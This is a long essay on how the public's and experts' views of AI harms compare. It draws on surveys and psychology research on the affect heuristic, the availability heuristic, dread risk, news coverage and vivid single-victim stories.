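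How expert and public concern about environmental harm compare depends heavily on the question asked. Environmental harm was not among the panel's five most common concerns, but more than half of American adults in the latest AP-NORC poll were highly concerned about it. Yet the Delphi panel gave it a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to prevent it. Only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10% under that assumption, so it is hard to say that experts find the public's concern about the environment absurd.

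### Risks that people rarely mention

Polls that list possible harms prompt people to consider risks they might never have thought of. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) relied more on participants to think of the risks themselves. They recruited 960 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, and gave each person one of 24 everyday scenarios involving a fictional chatbot called Waso. Many of the scenarios were based on real incidents. In one, the reader is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks Waso for nut-free recipes.

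Some participants read only the situation and said what might go wrong. Others also read what did go wrong (Waso suggests a recipe containing nuts) and rated how likely something similar was in the real world. This design separates the failures people think of on their own from those they find plausible after reading about them.

Participants in the first group mostly mentioned faults they could see on the screen. About 28% described unsatisfactory answers and 27% described hallucinations (false statements that a chatbot presents as fact). They rarely mentioned malicious use, or developers collecting and using data improperly, although both are common in public reports of AI incidents. Before reading any scenario, participants had explained their opinions of AI's impact on the world. Job losses came up in 12.8% of those answers and environmental damage in 11.6%, while 42.9% contained only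 praise.

People don't necessarily underestimate the risks they forget to mention. The participants who read about a failure tended to find misuse by people more likely than other kinds of failure, and everyone who read about students handing in essays written by Waso rated it very likely. In the German survey, the public also gave criminal misuse the highest risk rating of all 71 statements. People seem to know that criminals will use AI, but they don't think of it when they imagine asking a chatbot for a recipe.

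The scenarios may have encouraged this, because most cast the reader as the user, and people don't readily imagine themselves doing harm. The sample was also unusual, since 85% had used ChatGPT and the recruitment notice mentioned generative AI. People who use a tool every day probably notice its mistakes more than how its makers gathered the data. Participants who didn't use generative AI mentioned data collection more often, and one called the technology a product of "theft".

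The remaining gap is therefore mainly about salience. Improper data collection is the best candidate for a harm that the public overlooks, because ordinary users cannot see it happen. To show that people underestimate it, a survey would have to ask how common they think it is and compare their answers with a reliable count, which incident reports do not provide.

### Why experts are a weak benchmark

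Some experts have money at stake, which is one reason not to assume that they are right. Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 AI practitioners from universities and industry and 212 members of the public. They found that 31% of the practitioners but 4% of the public favored letting companies train AI on copyrighted work without the owners' consent. They point out that practitioners have a potential conflict of interest, because easier access to data could help their research and careers in a well-paid field.

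Self-interest doesn't explain everything the practitioners said. In the same survey, 46% of them thought AI's present effect on society was negative and 51% expected its future effect to be negative, compared with 83% and 77% of the public. A group simply defending its own industry would be unlikely to be so evenly split. Loakman and Lin recruited through university email lists, social media and a website where people swap surveys, so the percentages don't represent practitioners or the public as a whole.

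A second problem is that expertise in AI is relevant to only some of the survey questions. An AI researcher probably knows better than most people whether a system will soon be able to diagnose an illness, but psychologists are better placed to judge whether AI makes people lonely, and economists to judge whether new jobs will replace the old ones. The German experts were also less senior than the word "expert" suggests. Half had no more than five years' experience, and 11 of the 119 claimed only basic knowledge of AI. Brauner and colleagues also cite research showing that experts predict the future only slightly better than laypeople.

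Experts who work on AI risk may err in the other direction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risks may worry about them more than their peers do. Of the 826 people whose invitations could be tracked, 163 completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists often give extreme outcomes a much higher probability than do superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. In forecasting tournaments, estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Part of the gap between these estimates and the Delphi study's comes from the tournaments' much stricter definition of catastrophe (for example, 800 million deaths rather than one million).

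The strongest reason for caution is that the expert groups disagree with each other. Pew's AI authors were far more hopeful than the public about the economy. The technology experts in the Elon survey were more pessimistic than the public on most subjects:

| Expect AI's effect to be more negative than positive | Public | Technology experts |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 66% | 79% |
| Wealth inequality | 37% | 70% |
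| Politics and elections | 51% | 67% |
| Basic human rights | 41% | 54% |
| Employment opportunities | 55% | 43% |

A commentator could cite the Pew survey to argue that the public worries too much about AI, or the Elon University survey to argue that it worries too little. The two surveys defined experts differently and asked different questions.

Expert judgement is still useful when groups recruited in different ways agree on a question within their field. Criminal misuse meets these conditions fairly well. The German AI researchers thought it almost certain, the Delphi panel ranked weapons and cyberattacks as its top concerns, and the public agrees with both groups. The German researchers' strong view that human extinction "will not happen" cannot serve as a benchmark, because estimates from risk specialists and forecasters range from negligible to a few percent or more, depending on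 the group and the time period.

### Errors, forecasts and differences of value

These comparisons support calling very few of the public's beliefs about AI harms mistaken.

| Belief | What researchers can compare it with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot reply uses a bottle of water | Measurements and engineering estimates | False, but nobody knows how many people believe it |
| Waymo's taxis injure more people per mile than human drivers do | Crash reports from city streets | False there, but nobody knows how many people believe it |
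| AI will leave fewer jobs | Mixed employment records and divided experts | Unresolved forecast |
| AI will escape human control | Expert judgement that varies with the panel | Unresolved forecast |
| AI should not decide whom to hire | No measurement could settle it | Difference of value |

Differences in values are easy to mistake for errors because surveys report them as gaps between experts and the public. In the German survey, the public and the experts gave nearly the same risk rating to AI that decides on hiring, promotions and dismissals (58 and 56), but the public rated it as a much worse development (−46, compared with −22 for the experts). Learning more about the risk would not make the public agree with the experts, since the two groups already rate the risk about the same.

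Surveillance produced the opposite pattern. The experts rated AI that "supervises our behavior in public" at −51, while the public rated it at −22, perhaps because many people hope it will make the streets safer. The experts also considered it riskier and more likely than the public did, so part of the disagreement may be factual. But two people who know what a camera system does can still disagree about whether to accept it for the sake of safety.

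## How feelings about AI stand in for estimates of harm

Some disagreements about AI come from a lack of information rather than different values. Few people who answer surveys about AI have looked up crash records or how much water data centers use. Psychologists suggest that people in this position rely on a feeling, basing their judgments of both risk and usefulness on a single good or bad impression. They call this shortcut the affect heuristic, where "affect" means a feeling that something is good or bad. Nearly all the experiments on it concern older technologies such as nuclear power. The evidence on AI comes mainly from surveys, which can show that feelings and estimates are correlated but not which comes first.

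### Why risky things seem useless

The actual risks and benefits of technologies tend to rise together. Societies usually ban or abandon a dangerous technology that does little good, so the dangerous ones still in use, such as cars, mostly have large benefits. But people tend to judge riskier things as less beneficial, rating cigarettes, alcohol and food additives as very risky and not very beneficial, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as very beneficial and not very risky.

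In *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, Alhakami and Slovic (1994) measured in two ways whether people see riskier activities as less beneficial, and found this pattern both times. It depended on a person's overall opinion of the activity. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the opposite.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed an explanation, which works as follows for Maria, whose father's voice a criminal cloned:

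1. Over the years Maria attaches good and bad feelings to the things she hears about. The word "AI" now brings back the phone call and the empty bank account.
2. A pollster asks how risky AI is. She has no figure, and working one out would take time.
3. The bad feeling comes to mind at once, so she answers "very risky".
4. The pollster asks how useful AI is. The same feeling comes to mind, and she answers "not very".

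Maria may be right on both counts. The theory describes how she reaches her answers, and a feeling that comes from real experience can be a fair guide. The feeling misleads her when the pollster asks about something unrelated to that experience, such as how much water a chatbot uses.

Another possible explanation, which doesn't involve feelings, is that people asked about risk weigh a technology's benefits against its harms and report the difference, so a very useful technology gets a lower "risk" score. Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether feelings played a role.

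### Rating under time pressure, and reading about one side only

If people rely on feelings to save effort, they should do so more when they are in a hurry. Finucane and colleagues asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies, from bicycles to pesticides. An on-screen clock gave 28 of the students 5.2 seconds to answer, after which the computer beeped until they did. The other 26 had no time limit.

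For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between the students' risk and benefit ratings. A correlation of −1 means one rating always falls as the other rises, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average was −0.37 with the clock and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks it was −0.71 with the clock and 0.07 without.

The experiment was small, and the evidence is weaker than those averages suggest. When the researchers instead measured how each student's own ratings varied from item to item, the average correlations were −0.45 and −0.33, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. The unhurried students also answered quickly, taking about 5.5 seconds per item, only slightly longer than the 4.4 seconds the others took.

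The second experiment is more relevant to AI, because it tested what happens when people learn a fact. At the University of Oregon, 219 students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Depending on the group, the texts described only the risks, as high or low, or only the benefits, as high or low.

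The low-risk text on nuclear power described the industry's good safety record and the federal regulators at every plant. Students who read it lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text gave no information about benefits. Across all 12 combinations of text and technology, the change in the rating that the text addressed correlated at −0.75 with the change in the other rating.

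Individual students were much less predictable than these averages. The texts shifted the rating they addressed in the intended direction in only half of the 657 cases. Within that half, the other rating moved as the theory predicts 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time, and otherwise did not change. The affect heuristic therefore describes a tendency in groups, and it can't predict what one person will conclude from a reassuring fact.

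### What later studies confirmed

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, published their analysis plan and then repeated the second experiment with the same texts and 1,552 people, half in the United States and half in Britain. The correlation that was −0.75 in the original was −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one. Three of the four kinds of text had the predicted effect.

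| Text described | Average change in the other rating (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk −0.14 |

The theory predicts that people who learn a technology has few benefits will find it riskier, but they did not. In the original experiment, the only two exceptions to the predicted pattern were also low-benefit texts. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of small benefits may not arouse much feeling, or that people know useless technologies are seldom dangerous. If the same holds for AI, a warning about its dangers would also make it seem less useful, but learning that chatbots are no help at work would not make people more afraid of them.

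Neither experiment measured the students' feelings, so the role the theory gives to feelings remains an inference. Efendic and colleagues acknowledge this and mention other explanations. People may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". They may also be reasoning. For example, a reader who learns that regulators watch every nuclear plant could conclude that the industry is competently run and therefore expect more from it. Efendic and colleagues also cite research in which making examples easier to recall changed risk judgements more than feelings did.

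Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, tested whether people rate riskier activities as less beneficial only because they rate risk and benefit side by side. Young Swedish adults rated 64 activities, including skydiving, vaccination and playing chess. One group rated only the risks, another only the benefits, and a third both. The correlation across activities was −0.85 for the group that rated both and −0.86 between the two separate groups. This counts against the idea that people subtract one rating from the other on the questionnaire. It is weaker evidence that people misjudge the activities, because a sensible person could rate some items on the list, such as taking ecstasy, as risky and pointless, and others, such as reading a book, as safe and worthwhile.

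*The inverse relation between risks and benefits* (Sleboda and Lagerkvist, 2021) found that people who most enjoy thinking hard showed the affect heuristic most, the opposite of what we would expect if it were a lazy shortcut. The study surveyed 3,228 Swedes about five technologies, including pesticides, vaccines and genetic engineering of plants, and measured how much each person enjoys thinking hard. For genetic engineering of plants, the correlation between perceived benefit and perceived harm to humans was −0.51 among the 635 people who most enjoyed thinking and 0.36 among the 500 who least enjoyed it.

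Thoughtful people may work harder to make their opinions consistent, but the other group's positive correlation may come from inattention. That group's average harm and benefit ratings for all five technologies lay between 6.4 and 7.5 on an 11-point scale, whereas the thoughtful group's ran from 3.5 to 8.7. People who click on roughly the same number throughout a long questionnaire produce a positive correlation even if they have no opinion about the technologies. The thinking scale would also put many of them in the low group, because 18 of its 30 statements express a dislike of thinking. Someone who ticked "agree" every time would score 84, below the cutoff of about 88. The survey is therefore weak evidence that careless thinkers see risk and benefit accurately, but it does suggest that careful thinkers are not immune to the pattern.

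In *The Language of Affect Heuristic in Online Discourse*, Żelewska and Konat (2026) had four people label Reddit and X posts about AI and climate change. The affect heuristic was the most common label for faulty or shortcut reasoning, but the labelers disagreed widely about where it appeared. Among roughly 3,000 posts that all four read, one labeler found 25 cases and another found 594. Their agreement on a standard measure was 0.06, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Żelewska and Konat prefer another measure, which gives 0.82, but that figure is high largely because the labelers agreed that most posts contained no such reasoning. Readers can evidently rarely identify the influence of feelings in a post reliably.

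### Dread and the unknown

The affect heuristic doesn't explain why some dangers feel worse than others. From the 1970s on, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and other psychologists studied this by asking people to rate hazards on characteristics such as how controllable or how deadly they were. In one set of questionnaires, 175 people rated 90 hazards, from hair dye and bicycles to nuclear power plants, on 18 characteristics. The researchers then looked for characteristics whose ratings rose and fell together.

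Studies repeatedly find two groups of hazard characteristics. Hazards high in "dread risk" seem catastrophic and deadly and frighten people on a gut level. Hazards high in "unknown risk" are poorly understood by scientists and the people exposed to them. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), which tested nine characteristics, found both groups again. For half of the hazards, it also found a third group, lack of control and involuntary exposure, which older work often counted as part of dread.

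Laypeople's perception of overall risk closely follows dread, according to *Laypeople and Experts risk perception of Cloud Computing Services* (2015). Hazards that rank high on both dimensions are likely to become topics of public debate, while the public often underestimates those that rank low on both.

Loss of human control over AI would be catastrophic and nobody has seen it happen, so the theory predicts that people will worry about it too much. It predicts that they will worry too little about biased lending, which kills no one directly and whose causes researchers understand fairly well. The gaps between the public and the experts in the German survey fit this prediction, but they are weaker evidence for it because nobody knows whether the experts are right.

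Dread does not easily explain another result from the same survey. On the scale from −100 to 100, the public rated the personal risk from AI that "destroys humanity" at only 42, compared with 65 for AI that administers justice, 66 for AI that determines warfare and 67 for AI that supervises people's private lives. This may be partly because most people thought extinction unlikely. Still, several of the developments that worried the German public most involve a machine with power over people who never agreed to it. That resembles the third group of characteristics, lack of control and involuntary exposure, more than fear of a catastrophe.

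How much people dread a harm is also a poor guide to whether they will act on it. Someone can find extinction more frightening than unemployment and still sign only the petition about unemployment. In tests of campaign messages with 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, while messages about human extinction did worst in every demographic group.

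### How risk and benefit add up to an opinion of AI

The German survey also asked how positive or negative each development would be overall. Brauner and colleagues used regression, which finds the weights that best predict one answer from others, to see how the overall rating related to the ratings of risk and benefit. With all ratings on the scale from −100 to 100, their results amount to these formulas:

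public: overall value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

experts: overall value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Benefit counts about twice as much as risk for the public and about three times as much for the experts. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the same team's analysis of the public alone, reports weights of −0.504 for risk and 0.710 for benefit. The size of the risk weight depends on the analysis, but benefit weighs more in both.

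On average, the public dislikes AI more than experts do because it sees AI as riskier and less useful, and hardly at all because it weighs risk and benefit differently. The public's formula turns its average ratings, 34.7 for risk and −5.2 for benefit, into an overall value of about −20. The experts' formula gives about the same value for those ratings, because its smaller weight on risk is offset by a more negative starting point. The public's formula gives about 0 when applied to the experts' average ratings, 19.3 for risk and 15.3 for benefit.

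The formulas treat people's risk and benefit ratings as the basis of their overall opinion of AI. If the affect heuristic is right, the opinion came first and shaped the ratings. The close agreement among each person's answers is one sign of this. Germans who found AI risky overall also tended to find it useless, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among the experts. Risk and benefit ratings together predicted 82% of the variation in the public's overall ratings and 55% of the variation in the experts'. Many members of the public seem to have based all three ratings on one general opinion of AI. The experts were more likely to say that AI was both risky and useful, or neither.

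The method may have encouraged this. Participants gave each one-line statement five quick ratings, and Brauner and colleagues describe the result as an affective evaluation rather than a detailed assessment. Even so, the public rated some uses as both risky and useful. Self-driving cars scored 36 for risk and 22 for usefulness, while AI that diagnoses illnesses was seen as somewhat risky (21) and more useful (32). People's general feeling about AI evidently affects their estimates, but they still distinguish between uses.

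### Emotion, gender and the odds

Babiker, Almourad and colleagues, in *Do emotions matter in AI?* (2026), measured feelings directly, which the German survey did not. They showed 639 people in Britain and the Arab Gulf states four scenarios that varied how much of a task AI did and how high the stakes were. People who saw more risk trusted the AI less. After the researchers accounted for emotional responses, this link was no longer significant in Britain when both the stakes and the level of automation were low, but it remained in every other case.

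These results fit the idea that people use their feelings to judge risk, particularly when little is at stake and careful thought isn't worth the effort. They fit other explanations equally well. Everyone answered the questions about risk, emotion and trust in one sitting, so existing distrust of AI may have caused both the unease and the higher perceived risk.

A study of gender suggests that some of the fear reflects people's circumstances. *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey of 3,049 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. They attribute the difference to two causes, neither of which is a feeling about AI in particular. Women were more cautious about risk in general, as measured by a choice between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000. They were also more exposed to AI's effects on work, judging by their education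 and occupations.

Borwein and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants read about a company adopting generative AI, and varied the stated probability that this would be good for the workforce overall. As the odds got worse, support fell more sharply among women, the more cautious group, as it should among cautious people. Participants were therefore taking the odds into account rather than judging AI by a fixed feeling.

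### Data centers with and without "artificial intelligence"

If dislike of AI drives opposition to data centers, mentioning AI should make a data center less popular. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports a test of this in an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered American voters. The poll used two descriptions of data centers, one as facilities that power technologies "such as artificial intelligence (AI)" and the other as facilities that store information and process data.

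When the question mentioned AI, 35% of voters supported building data centers across the country and 55% opposed it, compared with 37% and 51% when it did not. If half the sample saw each version, chance alone could produce a difference of about four points. Mentioning AI made almost no difference for questions about building in the voter's own area or near home.

The change over time was far larger than the effect of the wording.

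| Support / oppose building data centers | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the United States | 65% / 14% | 45% / 42% | about 36% / 53% |
| In the voter's local area | 51% / 26% | 36% / 52% | 25–26% / 65% |
| On property near the voter's home | 37% / 40% | 23% / 64% | 17–18% / 73–74% |

National opposition to data centers rose by 39 points in 13 months, while the two wordings differed by four points. Feelings about AI may still have contributed to the rise. By April 2026 many voters probably thought of AI whenever they heard "data center", so removing the mention of AI may not have removed the association. The test would have been more informative in March 2025, when most voters had heard little or nothing about data centers near them.

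Opposition also rises as a data center gets closer to home, which a feeling about AI alone would not explain. A voter who objects to AI should object to a distant data center almost as much as to a nearby one, but someone worried about noise, wells or electricity bills has good reason to mind the nearer one more. Voters' reported concerns also suggest more than a feeling about AI. In December 2025, 65% were very concerned about energy prices, 55% about grid reliability and 51% about local resources such as water and land. In March 2025, voters answering in their own words mentioned energy demand more than anything else. People may partly be using these concerns to justify a dislike they already had, but the concerns are about problems a data center could actually cause its neighbors.

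### Distrust as a reason

Many people who fear AI distrust the companies that build it. According to the affect heuristic, this distrust is part of the bad feeling that people use in place of an estimate of harm. But distrust can also be a sensible response to not knowing. Someone who can't measure how much water a data center uses has to base their estimate on who is telling them and why.

Suppose that she thinks a planned data center is equally likely to use a lot of water or a little, and the company announces that it will use a little. If she trusts the company, she might expect it to say this nine times in ten when it is true and one time in ten, by mistake, when it is false. The probability of heavy use then falls from 50% to 10%:

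(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10

If she distrusts the company, she might expect it to say the same thing eight times in ten even when it is false. The probability then falls only to 47%:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.47

Her estimate hardly changes, and she has made no error of reasoning. Someone who saw only her answers before and after the announcement might conclude that dislike had made her ignore the facts.

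Distrust also produces the negative correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit that psychologists take as the mark of the affect heuristic. A person who thinks that companies hide the harms of their products and exaggerate the benefits will rate AI as riskier and less useful than the companies say, even if no feeling about AI drives both ratings.

Some evidence suggests that people who know more are warier of AI. A 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, cited by Brauner and colleagues, found that people with more education, more interest in politics and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw greater risks in AI. Li and colleagues, who tested reactions to the fictional chatbot Waso, cite the same pattern and add that people who had used ChatGPT tended to recognize its benefits. *LLMs for health* (2026), a study of health chatbots, also found that better-educated people saw greater risks. These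 findings suggest that fear of AI is not mainly a substitute for information, because if it were, these people should be the least afraid.

However, education isn't proof of good judgement. In the health study, people on the political left also saw greater risks than people on the right, and political views don't indicate whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice. People in the study who trusted institutions more saw greater benefits in health chatbots. They may reasonably rely on hospitals and regulators to weed out bad products, or their general good feeling about institutions may carry over to whatever those institutions offer.

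The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, argue more broadly against treating the public as biased. In their guide to risk communication, they call the distinction between "actual" and "perceived" risk misconceived and describe laypeople and experts as solving different problems. An engineer may be estimating injuries per million miles while a resident asks whether anybody will be held accountable for an injury. A resident who trusts neither the company nor the regulator can be very concerned about accountability and still estimate the injury rate correctly.

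But distrust, though a good reason to remain unsure, is a poor reason to be confident of a particular large number, such as a bottle of water per reply. It kept Maria near 50%, where she started, and could raise her estimate above that only if she thought the company was more likely to promise low water use when its use was high than when it was low. Distrust of the companies also gives no reason to dismiss evidence that doesn't come from them, such as Ren's revised estimate of about 15 mL per reply or the insurers' analysis of Waymo's crashes.

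An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving everyone the same low figure for water use and randomly varying whether it comes from the company or the local water utility. If people are reluctant to lower their estimates because they distrust companies, those who dislike AI should lower theirs much more when the utility supplies the figure. If they are answering from a feeling about AI, the source should make little difference.

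## How vivid cases and news coverage change what comes to mind

If a pollster asked Maria how common voice-cloning fraud is, she would probably say very common, because she remembers the call that emptied her father's bank account. Psychologists use the term "availability heuristic" for judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. It depends on what a person can remember, whereas in the affect heuristic a general feeling about AI influences every answer.

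Examples get into memory through personal experience, stories and repetition. When people estimate how often something happens, they search their memory for examples, and the more easily examples come to mind, the higher their estimate. This usually works because common events leave more examples in memory than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

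Tversky and Kahneman (1973), the psychologists who named the heuristic, demonstrated the failure in *Availability* by reading out lists of names. Each list had 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of 99 listeners, 80 judged that the sex with the famous names had more names on the list, although it had one fewer. Other listeners, asked to write down the names they remembered, recalled about 12 of the famous names and 8 of the others.

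### Judging what kills people

Real dangers are harder to study than lists of names, but causes of death have good records. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 111 people recruited through the University of Oregon's student newspaper and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, to compare 106 pairs of causes of death. For each pair, participants chose the cause they thought more likely to kill a randomly picked American in the next year and estimated how many times more likely it was.

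| Pair | Death statistics | Students' average judgement | Students who chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke, all accidents | Stroke 1.85 times as common | Accidents 25 times as common | 20% |
| Suicide, homicide | Suicide 1.3 times as common | Homicide 5 times as common | 32% |
| Asthma, tornadoes | Asthma 21 times as common | Tornadoes 3 times as common | 42% |
| Lightning, botulism | Lightning 52 times as common | Botulism 3 times as common | 37% |
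| Car accidents, diabetes | Car accidents 1.4 times as common | Car accidents 356 times as common | 99% |

The League members, whom the researchers considered some of the best-informed people in town, did little better on stroke (23% chose correctly). Both groups could usually pick the more common cause when it killed at least twice as many people as the other, so these errors are among the worst rather than typical.

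Availability is only part of the explanation. Participants in the study generally overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, which can happen because unsure people avoid extreme answers. Tornado deaths are rare as well as dramatic, so the students might have overestimated them for their rarity alone. Suicide and homicide make a fairer comparison because they were almost equally common, and the students greatly overestimated homicide, which newspapers cover far more. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that such errors remained after allowing for how common each cause was, and that people could not avoid them even when told to.

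Later work casts some doubt on the role of the news. *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) compared four explanations of how people judge which of two risks kills more. Two of them did about equally well, and neither depends on distorted news coverage. In one, people think of cases among their relatives, friends and acquaintances. In the other, they have a reasonable sense of how common each risk is, but their estimates drift toward the middle.

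### What newspapers print about death

The press covers deaths very unevenly. Combs and Slovic (1979), who were also on the team that studied judged causes of death, counted reports of deaths in two local American newspapers. *Charting Death* quotes their finding that there were about three times as many articles about homicides as about all diseases, and that the homicide articles tended to be more than twice as long. The quoted passage also gives almost 1,000 disease deaths for every homicide, which looks like a misprint. The rates that Lichtenstein and colleagues used give 92, so a homicide got, on average, roughly 280 times as many articles as a death from disease.

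Larger counts have since found the same pattern. Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* describes Calvin Isch's study of 823,406 articles that major American outlets published between 1999 and 2020. Heart disease received one article for every 323 deaths, while terrorism received 36 articles for every death, more than 11,000 times as much coverage per death.

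The website Our World in Data compared American deaths in 2023 with counts of articles from a news database. According to Ara's *What do we die of?*, heart disease made up 29% of the deaths in that comparison but 4.1% of the New York Times' coverage of causes of death, while terrorism made up less than 0.001% of deaths and 18% of the coverage. Homicide made up 52% of such coverage on Fox News.

Newspapers are supposed to report what is unusual, so this is not a journalistic failing. Readers go wrong when they judge how many people die from something by how many stories they remember about it. The studies of coverage measure only what outlets published, so they cannot show how many readers make this mistake.

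### AI and farming as threats to water

The nearest equivalent for AI comes from a writer whose newsletter is about getting people to eat less meat. The writer hand-coded 400 stories about water and industry from nine major American and British newspapers. AI appeared as a threat to water in about a third of them, and animal farming in one in twenty. The writer estimates that American animal farming uses about 130 times as much water as all the country's data centers, even on the assumptions least favorable to AI.

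The writer, who wants the public to blame farming more, coded the stories personally. Deciding whether a story treats an industry as a threat takes judgement, and someone who already believes newspapers are too easy on farmers may judge differently. A second coder who didn't know what the study was meant to find would have made the figures more trustworthy. Still, borderline cases alone probably wouldn't produce a gap of nearly seven to one.

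There are also good reasons for newspapers to treat the two industries differently. Farms have used enormous amounts of water for generations, so that use is rarely news. Data centers are new, and each one brings planning meetings and protests that reporters can cover. Even if every story is justified, readers could still misjudge how much water one industry uses compared with the other. In polls, more American adults are highly concerned about AI's environmental impact than about meat's, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish that newspapers are the reason.

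### People who have heard more are more negative

If coverage makes people worry, those who have seen more of it should worry more. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026) found this pattern in a January survey of 8,512 American adults. A quarter had heard or read a lot about data centers, half a little and the rest nothing. The last two columns of the table show how opinion among all adults then changed, based on Pew's follow-up survey, reported in Kennedy's *More Americans now say data centers are negative for the environment* (2026).

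| Data centers are mostly bad for ... | Heard a lot, January | Heard a little, January | All adults, January | All adults, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 63% | 48% | 39% | 54% |
| Home energy costs | 67% | 42% | 38% | 50% |
| Quality of life nearby | 51% | 35% | 30% | 49% |
| Local jobs | 26% | 16% | 15% | 24% |
| Local tax revenue | 23% | 13% | 12% | 21% |

The January figures can't show whether news stories turned people against data centers or people who already disliked them paid more attention to the news. A third factor could also explain both. Someone whose town is arguing over a planned site, for example, will hear a lot about data centers and may object to the noise regardless of the coverage. Men, college graduates and people in richer households were more likely to have heard a lot, and they differ from other people in many ways besides what they read.

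Some of the gap may come from people forming an opinion rather than changing one, since Pew found that people who had heard a lot were less likely to answer "not sure". Negative opinions also aren't necessarily mistaken. People who have read about data centers and electricity prices may know something that others don't.

Greater awareness can't account for the whole rise in negative opinion between January and the follow-up survey in August. If people who had heard equally much about data centers had kept their January opinions, 54% of adults would call data centers bad for the environment only if every adult had heard of them and 40% had heard a lot. For 49% to call them bad for quality of life, nearly nine in ten would need to have heard a lot. But Kennedy reports that many Americans were still unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them, so people who had heard equally much must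 have become more negative. The stories may have got worse, or more people may have been living near a construction site.

### One victim or many

An experiment can avoid these problems by controlling what people read. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes one that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. It applied the identifiable victim effect to AI. *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) defines this effect as people's willingness to spend more on saving identified victims than on saving the same number of unidentified ones.

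Ward's team wrote short stories about AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each risk had one version about a single victim and another that used statistics to show the scale of the problem. The team drafted the stories with ChatGPT, then edited them to keep the two versions consistent. The 1,794 participants, recruited through Prolific in the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

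Concern rose whichever story people read, but it ended up 0.06 points higher among those who read about a single victim than among those who read the statistics (standard error 0.03, p = 0.016). Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, so the effect is probably real, but it is tiny. The gap would be the same if the story with a named victim had led six in every hundred readers to answer one point higher than they would have after the statistics, and had made no difference to the other 94.

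The general rise in concern was the larger finding in practice, but it is less certain. The write-up mentions no group that read about something unrelated to AI, so some of the rise could come from asking people the same question before and after a frightening story.

Readers rated the single-victim stories as more vivid. In a statistical analysis of what explained the effect, vividness accounted for 0.04 of the 0.06 points, and the remaining 0.02 was indistinguishable from zero. How controllable the risks seemed did not explain the effect. One caption in the write-up reverses the vividness result, but this looks like a slip, because it would imply that vivid stories reduce concern. A more serious problem is that the experimenters controlled which story people read but not how vivid they found it, so readers alarmed for some other reason may have called the story vivid because they were alarmed.

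Research on the identifiable victim effect outside AI gives another reason for caution about vividness. In Jenni and Loewenstein's studies, the effect appeared to come mainly from the share of the endangered group that could be saved. A single identified victim is a group of one, so saving that person saves the whole group.

Ward's experiment supports the claim that a story about a single victim makes readers slightly more worried. It did not test whether the story also makes them overestimate how often facial recognition misidentifies people or how many deepfake victims there are, though Lichtenstein and colleagues' results suggest that it might.

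### When repetition feeds on itself

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how a striking claim can grow into a public belief. When people repeat the claim, it comes to mind more easily and so seems more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it.

Two kinds of social influence drive the process. People who know little about a subject treat other people's statements as evidence, and people who have doubts may keep quiet, or even join in, to avoid seeming callous or ignorant. Kuran and Sunstein also point to activists, companies and politicians who start cascades on purpose. Their best-known example is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls beside a chemical waste dump. They argue that alarm there in the late 1970s went far beyond the evidence of illness and led Congress to pass an expensive cleanup law.

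Repeated news reports can mislead because several may rest on one journalist's work. Suppose Maria thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a news report is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true. After five reports by journalists who each checked the facts, the odds are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 1 in favor, a probability of 97%. If four of the journalists copied the fifth, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%. Maria can seldom tell from the reports whether the journalists checked the facts or copied each other.

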